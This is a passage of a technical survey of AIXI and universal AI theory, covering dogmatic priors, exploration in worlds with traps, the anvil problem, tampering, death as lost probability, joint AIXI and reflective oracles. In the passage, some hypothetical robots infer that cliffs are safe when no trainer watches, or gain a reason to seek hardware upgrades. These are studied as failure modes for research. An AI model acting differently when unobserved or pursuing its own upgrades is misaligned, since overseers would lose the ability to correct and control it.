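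The agent presses the right button only when the left button gives very little. Suppose the left button gives 0.005 and the ordinary mixture values the right button at 0.6. Pressing right is then worth 0.0099 × 0.6, or about 0.0059, which is more than 0.005, so the agent switches. Any reward above 0 immediately eliminates ν, which had kept 99% of the weight until that step.

A smaller ε makes the agent obey at even lower rewards. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy and any margin, some reference machine keeps AIXI's expected reward within that margin of the policy's in every environment. In their example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy predicts only every third bit correctly. A dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to that policy, so it averages 1/3 per step, while random guessing would average 1/2. AIXI does succeed at this task if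 it cares only about the next reward. On the steps where the policy guesses wrong, such an agent comes to expect no reward from obeying, so it has nothing to lose by departing from the policy.

Requiring acceptable machines to have short compilers for one another would exclude the indifference prior when the lifetime is long, since running an ordinary program on that prior's machine takes m extra bits. It wouldn't exclude the dogmatic prior, because ordinary programs need only about seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01. The compiler in the other direction mainly has to describe π and ε, and a policy such as "always press left" has a very short description. Switching from the ordinary mixture to ξ′ adds fewer than eight bits to a predictor's log loss over all time, but an agent that makes the same switch can lose nearly all its reward.

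Leike later found a reference machine that leaves AIXItl, a computable approximation to AIXI, with no programs to choose from. AIXItl uses only programs that come with a short enough proof that they never overstate the reward they will obtain. While running a program, Leike's machine also searches for a contradiction in the system of arithmetic that the proofs use, and would output an impossibly high value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, and the machine produces the same outputs as an ordinary one. But by Gödel's theorem, consistent arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that any program on this machine never overstates its reward. Two machines can therefore define the same prior and still make AIXItl behave differently.

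### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a number:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the reward that policy π can expect in environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This sum is the policy's value in the mixture, which AIXI maximizes by definition, so AIXI gets the highest possible score if the same reference machine defines both the agent and the test. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the score as a formal definition of machine intelligence. It describes AIXI's optimality as relative to the prior, meaning that other agents can do better in particular environments but none has a higher expected reward under that prior.

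AIXI can do extremely badly when it is built on one reference machine and scored on another. Leike and Hutter pick a computable policy that scores close to the minimum on one machine, then use a dogmatic prior to make AIXI follow it. This agent is optimal by its own machine and close to the worst possible by the other. The scoring machine can also be chosen to make a given AIXI fail. If it gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven, AIXI scores below 0.001, and every policy that starts differently scores above 0.999. For any chosen margin, there is also a machine on which doing nothing comes within that margin of the top score.

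Even when the reference machine is fixed, an agent can score high without much that we would call intelligence. Rewards in the distant future count for almost nothing, so a table of AIXI's actions for the first k steps scores nearly as well as AIXI if k is large enough.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property doesn't depend on the weights, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has it, even one that always takes the same action. Suppose policy B did at least as well as policy A everywhere and better somewhere. The two policies must choose different actions after some history. Consider an environment that reproduces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes A's next action, and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable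 because its program needs to contain only a finite history and one action. A does better there than B, which contradicts the assumption.

### Beliefs about untried actions

The dogmatic prior is an extreme case of a limit on what any Bayesian agent can learn. If two environments assign the same probabilities to everything along the path the agent actually takes, the odds between them stay at their prior value.

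An agent can still have sensible beliefs about things it hasn't tried. If it has dropped stones from ten bridges and they all fell, most of the short programs that fit those cases also make an eleventh stone fall from an eleventh bridge. But some programs that fit equally well make the eleventh stone explode. The ten stones are no evidence against these programs, which have little weight only because the prior gave them little. On an ordinary machine, an environment like ν needs extra bits to describe the policy and the punishment, and 30 extra bits would give it odds of about one to a billion. This makes ν harmless in practice, but the odds come from the choice of machine, and the agent can't lower them while it follows the policy.

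Legg and Joel Veness suggested using a symmetric prior, under which an agent that acts at random scores exactly one half. One way is to require that replacing every reward r with 1 − r leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If π ignores rewards, ν then has an equally weighted counterpart in which the first departure from π leads to heaven. When these two environments have nearly all the weight, departing is worth about a half, so the agent soon abandons a policy that yields 0.02. But this change in behavior comes only from the prior, since the agent still has no evidence about where departing leads.

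An agent can also stop learning without having a strange prior. In 2010 Laurent Orseau refuted a conjecture of Hutter's by proving that for every universal prior, there are computable environments in which AIXI never comes to act optimally. The agent eventually decides its current strategy is good enough. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example. A safe button always gives a reward of 0.5. A second button gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second button never working and 1/4 to it working from the start, and spreads the remaining 1/4 over later starting points. Each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before.

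Trying the second button once at the start is worth at least 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.45, or 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always pressing the safe button, so the agent should explore. But suppose it tries the second button at step 100 and gets 0. The probability that this button will ever work is then 1/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent presses the safe button from then on. If the second button starts working at step 150, the agent loses half the available reward at every later step, even though its beliefs were reasonable throughout.

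### Making the agent explore

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Tor Lattimore and Hutter proposed two standards of success that don't depend on a prior. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, its expected reward approaches the best it could get from its current position. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its average shortfall over time goes to zero. AIXI meets neither standard, but agents with extra exploration can meet at least the weaker one on any reference machine if their discounting satisfies certain conditions.

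Lattimore's BayesExp, for example, alternates between acting as AIXI does and seeking information. At each step it calculates how much it could expect to learn by exploring. If this exceeds a threshold that gradually falls to zero, it ignores reward and explores for an *effective horizon*, the period after which discounting makes further rewards negligible. With the dogmatic prior and ε = 0.01, testing whether the punishment is real would provide about 0.08 bits of information, so BayesExp departs from π and runs the test once the threshold falls below that amount.

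A Thompson sampling agent draws one environment at random according to its posterior weights, acts for an effective horizon as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. Under the same dogmatic prior, about one draw in 101 comes from the ordinary mixture instead of ν, and the agent eventually draws an environment in which departing looks best. Leike proved that the expected shortfall of Thompson sampling goes to zero in every environment in the class.

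Thompson sampling can take a long time to find the best action. Suppose an agent faces 1,001 levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others always gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Bayesian agent pulls the first lever forever and loses 10 units of reward over 1,000 steps, compared with always pulling the best lever. Thompson sampling loses about 500, because it tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one.

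An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis consistent with its data, so it would ignore ν as long as a more favourable hypothesis remained. Cohen and colleagues note that optimism is known to give weak asymptotic optimality only in restricted sets of environments. In a class as large as AIXI's, there is always an environment consistent with the data in which an untried action leads to heaven, so optimism alone gives the agent little reason to prefer one experiment to another.

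The agent can also explore at random. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) describe an agent, AIQI, that predicts its own future reward directly, without modelling the environment, and takes a random action with a small fixed probability. They prove that, for any positive margin, AIQI has settings that eventually keep its shortfall below that margin. The proof requires a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's prior must give positive weight to the correct prediction of its own rewards. By contrast, no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can guarantee that its shortfall eventually stays below a margin smaller than 1/4.

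### Exploration in a world with traps

These guarantees are less attractive if some mistakes are permanent. Both kinds of asymptotic optimality compare the agent with the best policy from its current situation. An agent trapped in an inescapable pit therefore counts as optimal, because every policy does equally badly there. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, recommends taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt" for this reason.

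One might instead require the agent's total reward to keep up with that of the best policy from the beginning. Leike shows with a simple example that no agent can guarantee this. In one environment, the first action leads to heaven if it is 0 and to hell if it is 1, and in another environment the outcomes are swapped. Whatever the agent does first, it loses one unit of reward per step forever in one of them. Leike proves that the average loss of Thompson sampling per step goes to zero if the environment always lets the agent recover from its mistakes and the discounting satisfies some further conditions. But recoverability is a substantial assumption about the world, since it excludes fatal accidents.

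Cohen and colleagues show that the danger is unavoidable for any strongly asymptotically optimal agent, provided that the true environment doesn't offer nearly full reward forever. Suppose the agent gave up on some plan after n attempts. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one except that attempt n + 1 leads to heaven. The agent would behave the same way in both environments and miss heaven in the second, contradicting its optimality guarantee. It must therefore try every computable plan infinitely often, in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring. If one of those plans has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 1 in 23,000. In the long run the agent is either destroyed or loses access to any means of destroying itself, and they count the latter as incapacitation. They prove a slightly weaker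 result for weakly optimal agents.

One author recalls wondering as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful and could never rule it out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

The remedies can lead an agent into traps in different ways. BayesExp takes actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous if they are informative enough. Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis from its posterior and acts as if it were true, so if 1% of the posterior weight is on there being treasure at the bottom of a pit, the agent enters the pit on about one draw in a hundred. An optimistic agent enters any pit that contains treasure under the most favourable hypothesis it has not ruled out. An agent like AIQI can fall in even after it has learned what the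 pit is, because it sometimes acts at random. If one of two actions is always fatal and the agent acts at random 1% of the time, its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is below 1%.

Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worth it. They also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who may be human. Mentee usually takes the action it believes is best, but it sometimes lets the mentor choose, more often when it expects to learn more that way. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and defers to the mentor less and less often. The proof requires Mentee's prior to give positive weight to the mentor's actual policy, and Mentee's safety depends on the mentor avoiding the traps. In their simulation of a world with irreversible mistakes, Mentee did better than both a weak mentor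 and the asymptotically optimal agents.

A mentor tests Mentee's dogmatic beliefs only if the mentor happens to take an action that Mentee, because of its prior, expects to go badly. If the mentor also always presses the left button, Mentee may never learn what the right button does.

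## The boundary between the agent and its environment

Critics argue that AIXI's mathematics puts the agent outside the world, where nothing can break it. They call AIXI a *Cartesian dualist*, after René Descartes, who held that the mind is a different kind of thing from the body. The *Cartesian boundary* is the assumed division between an agent that chooses and a world that it interacts with only through fixed input and output channels. The critics consider this a deeper problem than a lack of evidence about untried actions, which any learner can face. For example, a robot that has never dropped an anvil on its own processor has no direct evidence of what would happen if it did.

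### What "dualist" can mean

People use the label for several claims that are easy to run together.

One commitment in AIXI is that the channels between the agent and its environment never change. At every step, the agent sends an action from a fixed set and receives a percept from a fixed set. A real processor also gives off heat, and radiation sometimes corrupts its bits, but the formalism has no channel for either.

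Another assumption is that nothing in the world ever overwrites AIXI's policy, which is how Wyeth and Hutter describe its dualism. This assumption enters through the formula for V, where the value of the current action includes a maximum over actions at every later step. AIXI therefore plans as if it will always be there to choose the best action, with a correct record of everything that has happened.

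The last claim is that no environment in AIXI's class can contain AIXI. An environment that included the computer running AIXI would have to compute AIXI's actions to determine what that computer does next, but AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in the class. Wyeth and Hutter trace this to AIXI choosing actions that maximize expected reward instead of sampling them from its own beliefs.

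An agent can have fixed channels and still be part of a world that a program can simulate. For example, a thermostat has fixed channels, and a program can easily simulate a house with a thermostat in it. Researchers have also rebuilt AIXI so that its class of environments includes worlds that contain it, while keeping the channels. AIXI is incomputable, but even its computable approximation, AIXItl, can't consider an exact model of itself. AIXItl considers programs of up to l bits that run for up to t steps per decision, and its own running time is about t · 2^l. If l is 1,000, AIXItl needs more than 10^300 times as long as any program it considers.

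Solomonoff induction shares only some of this.

| Claim | AIXI | Solomonoff induction |
|---|---|---|
| The channels never change | True of actions and percepts | True of the incoming data |
| Nothing overwrites the policy | True | Doesn't arise, because there are no actions to plan |
| No hypothesis can contain the learner | True | True of worlds that depend on M's exact forecasts, but M itself is in the class |

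The last row needs some explanation. Sterkenburg shows that M's forecasts are only limit-computable, even though M belongs to the class it mixes. Suppose a trader buys shares whenever M gives a price rise a probability above one half, and these purchases affect the prices M is predicting. The prices may then have no computable source, in which case M's convergence theorem doesn't apply to them. This problem doesn't arise if nobody acts on the forecasts.

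### Bensinger's case against AIXI

In 2013 and 2014 the writer Rob Bensinger, drawing on the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that AIXI would be a poor ideal even for someone with unlimited computing power. In Yudkowsky's example, we somehow build AIXI, reward it for scientific discoveries and let it design its own experiments. It might then drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens.

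Bensinger mainly argues that such an agent can't believe in its own death. Its hypotheses produce percepts, so it can predict which percepts would follow the anvil, but not whether anyone would be there to receive them. An obvious fix is to include programs that stop producing percepts when the anvil lands. Bensinger replies that stopping takes extra instructions, and that an agent whose percepts have never stopped has no evidence for adding them. He compares this to a person who has burned and cut themselves in several unlikely ways while making toast, but would hardly conclude that making another slice will end the universe. AIXI would find an end to all percepts about as far-fetched.

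He also argues that AIXI won't properly protect its hardware. It could learn a lot about the computer inside the robot by using a mirror or a scanner that reads its own transistors, but it would treat that computer as one more object in the world, not as the thing that makes its choices. It might even expect to lift heavier objects by telepathy after the anvil fell, because the clumsy robot arm would no longer be in the way. A person who sees others die can conclude "I am like them, so I will die too". AIXI can't reason this way because none of its hypotheses contains anything that works as it does.

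Self-modification raises a similar difficulty. An agent that can't represent its reasoning as a physical process has no reason to expect a faster processor to improve its later decisions, or a botched repair to spoil them. Its designers could reward changes that look like upgrades, but AIXI would then pursue whatever earns the reward, which might do little to improve its decisions.

At least one premise of this argument is too strong, because the class of lower semicomputable environments includes environments that stop. This is why the probabilities that AIXI's mixture assigns to the next percept can sum to less than one. AIXI therefore gives some weight from the start to its percepts ending, and the dispute is about whether it could ever expect that, or something equally bad, in the right circumstances.

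### A robot that could drop an anvil

One of three AIXI specialists who commented anonymously on Bensinger's posts imagined AIXI running on a fantastic new chip inside a robot that receives its rewards by radio. This specialist saw no real distinction between getting no more percepts and getting the same blank percept forever with a fixed reward. An environment of the second type is ordinary, since a program can wait for some event, such as an anvil hitting the chip, and from then on ignore all actions and keep the reward at zero.

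Suppose the robot now earns a steady reward of r per step, on a scale from 0 to 1. It gives probability p to "ruin", meaning that the anvil brings a reward of 0 forever, and q to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever. It gives the remaining probability to nothing changing. If we measure value so that full reward forever is worth 1, leaving the anvil alone is worth r, and dropping it is worth q + (1 − p − q) · r. The robot therefore drops the anvil if

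q · (1 − r) > p · r.

If r is 0.5, the robot drops the anvil only if heaven is more probable than ruin. If r is 0.9, heaven must be more than nine times as probable, so a well-rewarded robot is more careful. Without any evidence about anvils or damage, the reference machine determines the ratio of q to p, and some machines would make the robot drop the anvil immediately.

The specialist accepted that AIXI might do so before learning that this was bad. But so might any learner, including a human, and knowing its own algorithm wouldn't help. Parents keep small children away from cliffs and hot stoves for this reason, and the specialist thought engineers could protect AIXI in the same way.

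The robot can also learn from smaller accidents. Suppose it has seen that a cracked lens blurs its picture and that its left arm stops moving when someone cuts a cable. A short program can predict both events with the general rule that signals pass only through working parts. That rule also implies that if an anvil crushes the part where all the cables meet, the picture will go dark permanently and commands will have no effect. If the robot has seen its reward fall whenever it could do less, it can also expect zero reward. A program that predicts heaven after the anvil needs an exception for this one part. If the exception takes 20 extra bits, ruin is about a million times as probable as heaven, and the robot leaves the anvil alone unless its current reward is below about a millionth.

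This answers much of Bensinger's argument from simplicity. He compares a program that ends the percepts with one that continues them as before. The second is shorter if nothing has ever interrupted the percepts, but once the robot has learned that they depend on its parts, the second program needs the extra instructions. The evidence would be even better if AIXI ran on several machines that were in different places and shared their data. When one broke, percepts from its location would stop and commands sent there would do nothing, so the agent could observe the effects of losing one processor without losing them all.

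Bensinger's objections to teaching by reward are stronger. Suppose trainers give the robot a small penalty whenever it approaches a cliff. These penalties don't rule out a large reward at the bottom. The robot may also notice that the penalties come only when a trainer's hand moves towards a button, and conclude that the cliff is harmless when nobody is around. A robot that has seen how its parts fail, by contrast, has a reason to expect that a fall would destroy it whether or not anyone is watching.

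Hutter has long told Cole Wyeth that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. People believed in immaterial souls for most of history and mostly managed well. But they also felt pain, and people who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly, sometimes fatally. So I think an agent with a false theory of itself can survive if it has another source of caution. A designer could give a robot one, such as sensors that lower its reward when its body is in danger.

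The specialist answered the point about self-modification with another example, in which a fault after step 718 makes the right arm move whenever AIXI chooses to move the left. A world with this fault is just another environment. AIXI would still record its action as "left", but it would see the right arm move and could learn to choose differently. The same is true of any change to its actions or sensors that a program could compute. A chip that already computes AIXI exactly doesn't need upgrades, and the rest of the robot is ordinary hardware that AIXI can learn to improve.

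This is a good reply on behalf of exact AIXI. But nobody can build that chip, and a real robot would run an approximation that more computing power could improve.

### Tampering with the processor

Wyeth replied that critics had never argued the anvil problem rigorously. Nobody can guarantee that AIXI will learn to protect itself, but this doesn't prove that it will destroy itself. While discussing this, he and Hutter found that they had been using slightly different definitions of AIXI, which imply different behavior after an action it wouldn't have chosen. The usual formula for the best policy doesn't specify what AIXI does then, because such an action never occurs unless something overwrites the policy.

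Suppose engineers put electrodes in the robot's processor and make the robot press the right button when it would have pressed the left. Under the more direct definition, AIXI takes the history as given and chooses the best next action. Wyeth compares it to a video-game player whose incompetent friend has been using the controller and now hands it back. The player has seen what the friend's button presses did, but the presses themselves carry no information about the rules of the game. AIXI therefore learns nothing from the electrodes about how its processor affects its actions, and it has no reason to infer that an anvil dropped on the processor would affect them more.

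Wyeth's alternative agent ignores its record of past actions. Instead, it uses the percepts it remembers to calculate what AIXI would have done at each earlier step. If the camera shows the robot pressing the right button but the calculation gives "left", the agent attributes the difference to the environment.

Let μ be the environment and let f be the rule by which tampering turns intended actions into actual ones. Let μ_f be a second environment that applies f to each intended action and passes the result to μ. Wyeth proved that his agent, when tampered with by f in μ, receives every sequence of percepts with the same probability as an untampered AIXI would in μ_f. The two therefore have the same expected reward. If f is computable and μ is in AIXI's class of environments, then μ_f is in that class too, so the agent handles tampering as well as AIXI handles any other feature of its environment.

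Wyeth's solution to the anvil problem builds on this theorem with a less formal argument. Before giving the robot powerful arms, engineers let it study the world and tamper with its processor in harmless ways. The simplest explanation of the altered actions is that they follow from the processor's physics. The same physics implies that an anvil would alter the robot's actions permanently, perhaps with zero reward forever. The robot therefore avoids the anvil, even though it still can't believe that its choices depend on the processor.

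Several things are missing from this solution:

- **Evidence from tampering.** The agent learns about its own hardware by seeing its actions go wrong. Wyeth suspects that it could not learn that it is part of the world just by observing that computers exist.
- **A reliable memory.** The agent reconstructs its choices from remembered percepts. If a fault changed those memories, it would calculate what AIXI would have done in a history that never happened, and the theorem wouldn't apply.
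- **An account of upgrades.** A real robot would make worse choices than AIXI, and its calculations would improve as it got more computing power. It might then mistake its own earlier errors for tampering and conclude that more computing power prevents tampering, which would give it a reason to seek upgrades. Wyeth has not been able to prove that this would happen, because the approximations may not improve steadily.

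Damage is also easier to predict than improvement. A robot can estimate the results of losing an arm or half its memory, but to predict what a much smarter version of itself would do, it would have to do much of that version's thinking. Bensinger was wrong that an agent like AIXI can't take its own destruction into account, but his point about self-modification still holds for any agent someone could build.

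### Lost probability as death

So far the robot has represented its destruction as a dark screen and a reward of zero. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose that AIXI already has a more literal representation of death in the probability that its mixture loses. For an environment ν, a history h and an action a, the loss at the next step is

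L(h a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a), summed over all percepts e.

After an action a, the probabilities AIXI assigns to the possible next percepts sum to less than 1. "Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" interprets the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies after taking a. A policy gives an action only for a history that ends in a percept, so if the next percept never comes, the agent can't act again. On this reading, AIXI always gives its own death some probability.

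Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximizing agent would behave the same way if death were an ordinary percept. They add a "death percept" to the environment and give it the lost probability, L(h a). Once it occurs, it repeats forever with a reward of 0. The environment then loses no probability, and every policy keeps the same value because the added histories contribute only zeros to the sum. Lost probability therefore acts like a permanent state with a reward of 0, although the designer doesn't have to specify that reward.

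Because death has an implicit reward of zero, adding the same amount to every reward can change what an agent prefers. Normally it would make no difference. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a robot on a clifftop path can either keep walking for a reward of 0.4 per step or jump and certainly die. Walking is worth 0.4 and jumping 0, so the robot walks. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, walking is worth −0.6 and the robot jumps. Jumping is still worth 0 because a dead agent receives no rewards to subtract from.

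Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death if rewards can't be negative and some available action has a value other than zero. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

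Reading the lost probability as ignorance can avoid this dependence on the reward scale. Wyeth and Hutter consider a pessimistic rule that values each policy by the worst way of distributing the lost probability over possible continuations. The worst continuation gives the lowest possible reward forever. That reward is 0 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the rule agrees with the death reading, and −1 when they lie between −1 and 0.

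| Range of rewards | Keep walking | Jump, if lost probability is death | Jump, under the pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

Under the pessimistic rule, the robot keeps walking on both scales. But Wyeth and Hutter point out that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

### What survival teaches the agent

An agent that doesn't know its environment can learn about the risk of death only by surviving. Suppose one hypothesis gives it a 10% chance of dying at each step, and another predicts the same percepts in the same proportions but with no risk. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis against the safe one by 0.9. After 100 steps, they have fallen by a factor of about 38,000. If the risky hypothesis is true, the agent has only about one chance in 38,000 of surviving that long, but if it does,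 it will be confident that it was never in danger.

Martin and colleagues prove that the odds an agent assigns to a risky environment over its safe counterpart never rise while the agent survives, even if the risky one is real. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from that. They find this counterintuitive, but the updating seems right to me, since a long run of survival is more likely in a safe world. However, a designer who looks only at surviving agents will find them overconfident.

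AIXI doesn't necessarily conclude that nothing can kill it. On the clifftop path, a robot with non-negative rewards that expects the jump to be fatal never jumps, so, like an agent with a dogmatic prior, it never tests its belief. It can become certain that it will survive if it stays on the path and still believe that jumping would kill it. A robot that begins with a strong belief that an anvil would kill it can likewise keep that belief forever, but the theorems don't explain where the belief would come from.

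### Does lost probability track death?

Lost probability would protect the robot only if it were high when an anvil was about to hit the processor. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to coincide with the chance of death. M loses probability wherever a short program stops printing, and many such points have nothing to do with danger. For example, the guaranteed minimum loss is larger at a simple step number such as 2^20. Conversely, AIXI could be sure that an anvil would destroy its body and still expect percepts to continue, as a black screen with no reward. Leike and Hutter describe a version of M without the programs that stop, and an agent with a similar prior could represent its destruction this way.

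The reading is mathematically sound. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses it to define a random sequence that may be finite, where the probability lost at x is the chance that the sequence is exactly x. But the same numbers also fit a process that never ends. *Predictability and Randomness* (2024) describes this second reading, in which M's values are lower bounds on the probabilities of an endless process and the lost probability is the slack in those bounds. The second reading has a technical advantage, because a program can approximate its lower bounds on the next bit's probability from below. No program can do this for the forecasts on the reading where the process may stop.

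Sterkenburg objects to the death reading for a different reason. Defenders of Solomonoff induction justify its simple setting, the prediction of one bit after another, by arguing that any prediction problem can be put in that form. If so, a learner should also be able to encode the end of the universe, or its own death, in the bits if it needs to predict that event. Each percept could begin with a bit that is 1 while the agent is alive and 0 from then on.

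An agent needs hypotheses about its death for planning, before the bit arrives, so the encoding is useful even though a dead agent can't read it. The death percept that Martin and colleagues add to the environment is an encoding of this kind, and they prove that an agent loses nothing by using it. Encoding death also doesn't remove the lost probability, because a universal prior over the new sequences still includes programs that stop printing. Since death now has its own symbol, this remaining loss must represent something else.

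## Universal agents that model themselves as part of the world

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) asks whether AIXI is self-aware in the technical sense of having and using a model of itself, including parts of its own algorithm. The original AIXI isn't, because its hypotheses take the agent's actions as inputs and never predict them. Researchers have since designed agents that do predict their own actions. Each design partly removes the boundary between agent and world, and most still need unlimited computing power.

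### Joint AIXI

The smallest change is to write actions and percepts as one sequence, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on, and let M predict all of it. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* mentions this option in its outlook, suggesting that one could treat the agent's actions as random variables with a universal distribution and then condition on them. Wyeth and Hutter call such an agent joint AIXI. They found no solid proof for the general assumption that it would fail, and analysed it themselves.

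Joint AIXI plans with the same formula as AIXI, but its probability for the next percept is

M(h a e) / M(h a),

where h is the history, a the action and e the percept. In AIXI, taking an action leaves the weights of the hypotheses unchanged. In joint AIXI, each hypothesis also predicts the action, so an action raises the weight of the hypotheses that expected it.

Suppose joint AIXI gives equal weight to two hypotheses. In the first, the reward is always 1 and the agent presses the right button 90% of the time. In the second, the reward is always 0 and the agent presses the right button 10% of the time. The button doesn't affect the reward in either hypothesis. Pressing right raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 90%, and pressing left lowers it to 10%, so joint AIXI presses right. An agent that updated only on percepts would have no preference.

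This way of choosing is a form of *evidential decision theory*, which judges an action by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. *Causal decision theory* considers only what the action causes.

Wyeth and Hutter consider joint AIXI in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Because this environment has a short program, dominance limits the total loss of AIXI's mixture to a small amount, whatever the agent does. But Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the whole run of correct rewards shrinks to zero, so its loss grows without limit. Their proof uses the result that M can fail to learn that every even bit copies the bit before it, treating actions as the odd bits and rewards as the even bits.

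Normalizing M solves the problem for deterministic worlds. Wyeth and Hutter show that if such a world never stops producing percepts, the normalized probability of the actual next percept approaches 1, however the actions are chosen. Whether this also holds in worlds with randomness remains open.

The negative theorem assumes an adversary who picks the actions to defeat M, but the real agent picks its own actions, so the theorem doesn't show that joint AIXI would fail if it were run. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because joint AIXI, like AIXI, is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so nothing guarantees that M can predict what it does. But its actual policy may never produce the sequences that defeat M. In the echo world, an agent that learned to collect the reward would choose 1 forever. That sequence is computable, so M's forecasts on it converge. Wyeth and Hutter leave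 open whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments.

They also describe a mixture that avoids the failure by first turning each joint hypothesis into an environment, then updating the weights on percepts alone. This mixture dominates both AIXI's and joint AIXI's, so it learns the echo world whatever the actions are. It still contains hypotheses that treat actions as evidence, but they gain weight only by predicting percepts well.

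Joint AIXI drops the assumption that actions come from outside everything the agent models. It still assumes fixed channels and unlimited computation, and its hypotheses still do not include its own policy.

### Reflective oracles

Including an agent's policy in its own hypothesis class requires solving a problem of self-reference. Suppose two agents each try to predict the other by running the other's program. The first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither simulation finishes. A halting oracle doesn't help, because it answers questions only about ordinary programs, and these agents would be programs that use the oracle.

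Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to deal with this. A question to the oracle names a program T, an input x and a threshold p, and asks whether T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p. T may flip coins, and it may put questions to the same oracle. If T always outputs a bit, the rules are:

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
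- If the probability is less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

The third rule prevents the contradiction that usually rules out such a device. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If 1 − r were above ½, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, which would make 1 − r equal to 0. If 1 − r were below ½, the oracle would have to answer no every time, which would make 1 − r equal to 1. So r must be ½, which puts the program's probability of outputting 1 exactly on the threshold, where random answers are allowed. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for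 Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that every reflective oracle must give this program a 50-50 answer. With a threshold of 0.3, the same reasoning makes the oracle answer yes 70% of the time.

A program can therefore never use the oracle to determine which bit it is about to output and then output the other one. But it can determine its own probabilities to any precision without simulation, so there is no regress. Each query with a new threshold halves the range where the probability could lie, so 20 queries narrow it to about one part in a million.

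Some programs run forever without outputting anything. If a program T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle picks some value from 0.3 to 0.5 and answers as if that were the probability of a 1. This turns every program into a distribution whose probabilities sum to 1.

### A grain of truth for agents that model each other

A Bayesian agent is sure to learn to predict another agent if its prior gives the other's policy positive weight. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth in 1993. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best policies for agents whose priors give every policy in the class positive weight.

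The difficulty is circular. Suppose agents A and B each have a list of policies the other might follow. A's best policy depends on A's list and may not be on B's. If we add it to B's list, B's best policy changes, and the new one may be missing from A's list. Two AIXIs facing each other have this problem because neither one's policy is computable enough to appear in the other's hypotheses.

Kalai and Lehrer gave a small class of policies that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each policy in the class cooperates until some fixed step or until anyone defects, whichever comes first, and then defects permanently. An agent's best reply to any belief about which of these policies it faces is also in the class. But the class covers only one known game and a very narrow range of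 behaviour.

Wyeth and colleagues solve the general problem with the class of all policies that programs can compute using one shared reflective oracle. This class contains every computable policy. It also contains a mixture that dominates the whole class, which can serve as an agent's prior about the others. And it contains the best replies, because the oracle can compare two actions. Let V(left) and V(right) be the values of two actions, between 0 and 1. The agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

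½ · (1 + V(left) − V(right))

and asks whether this exceeds one half. If the values are 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, the oracle always answers yes, and the agent goes left. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because either action is optimal. Recognizing ties was one of the things that made exactly optimal AIXI so hard to compute, and here the agent never has to do it.

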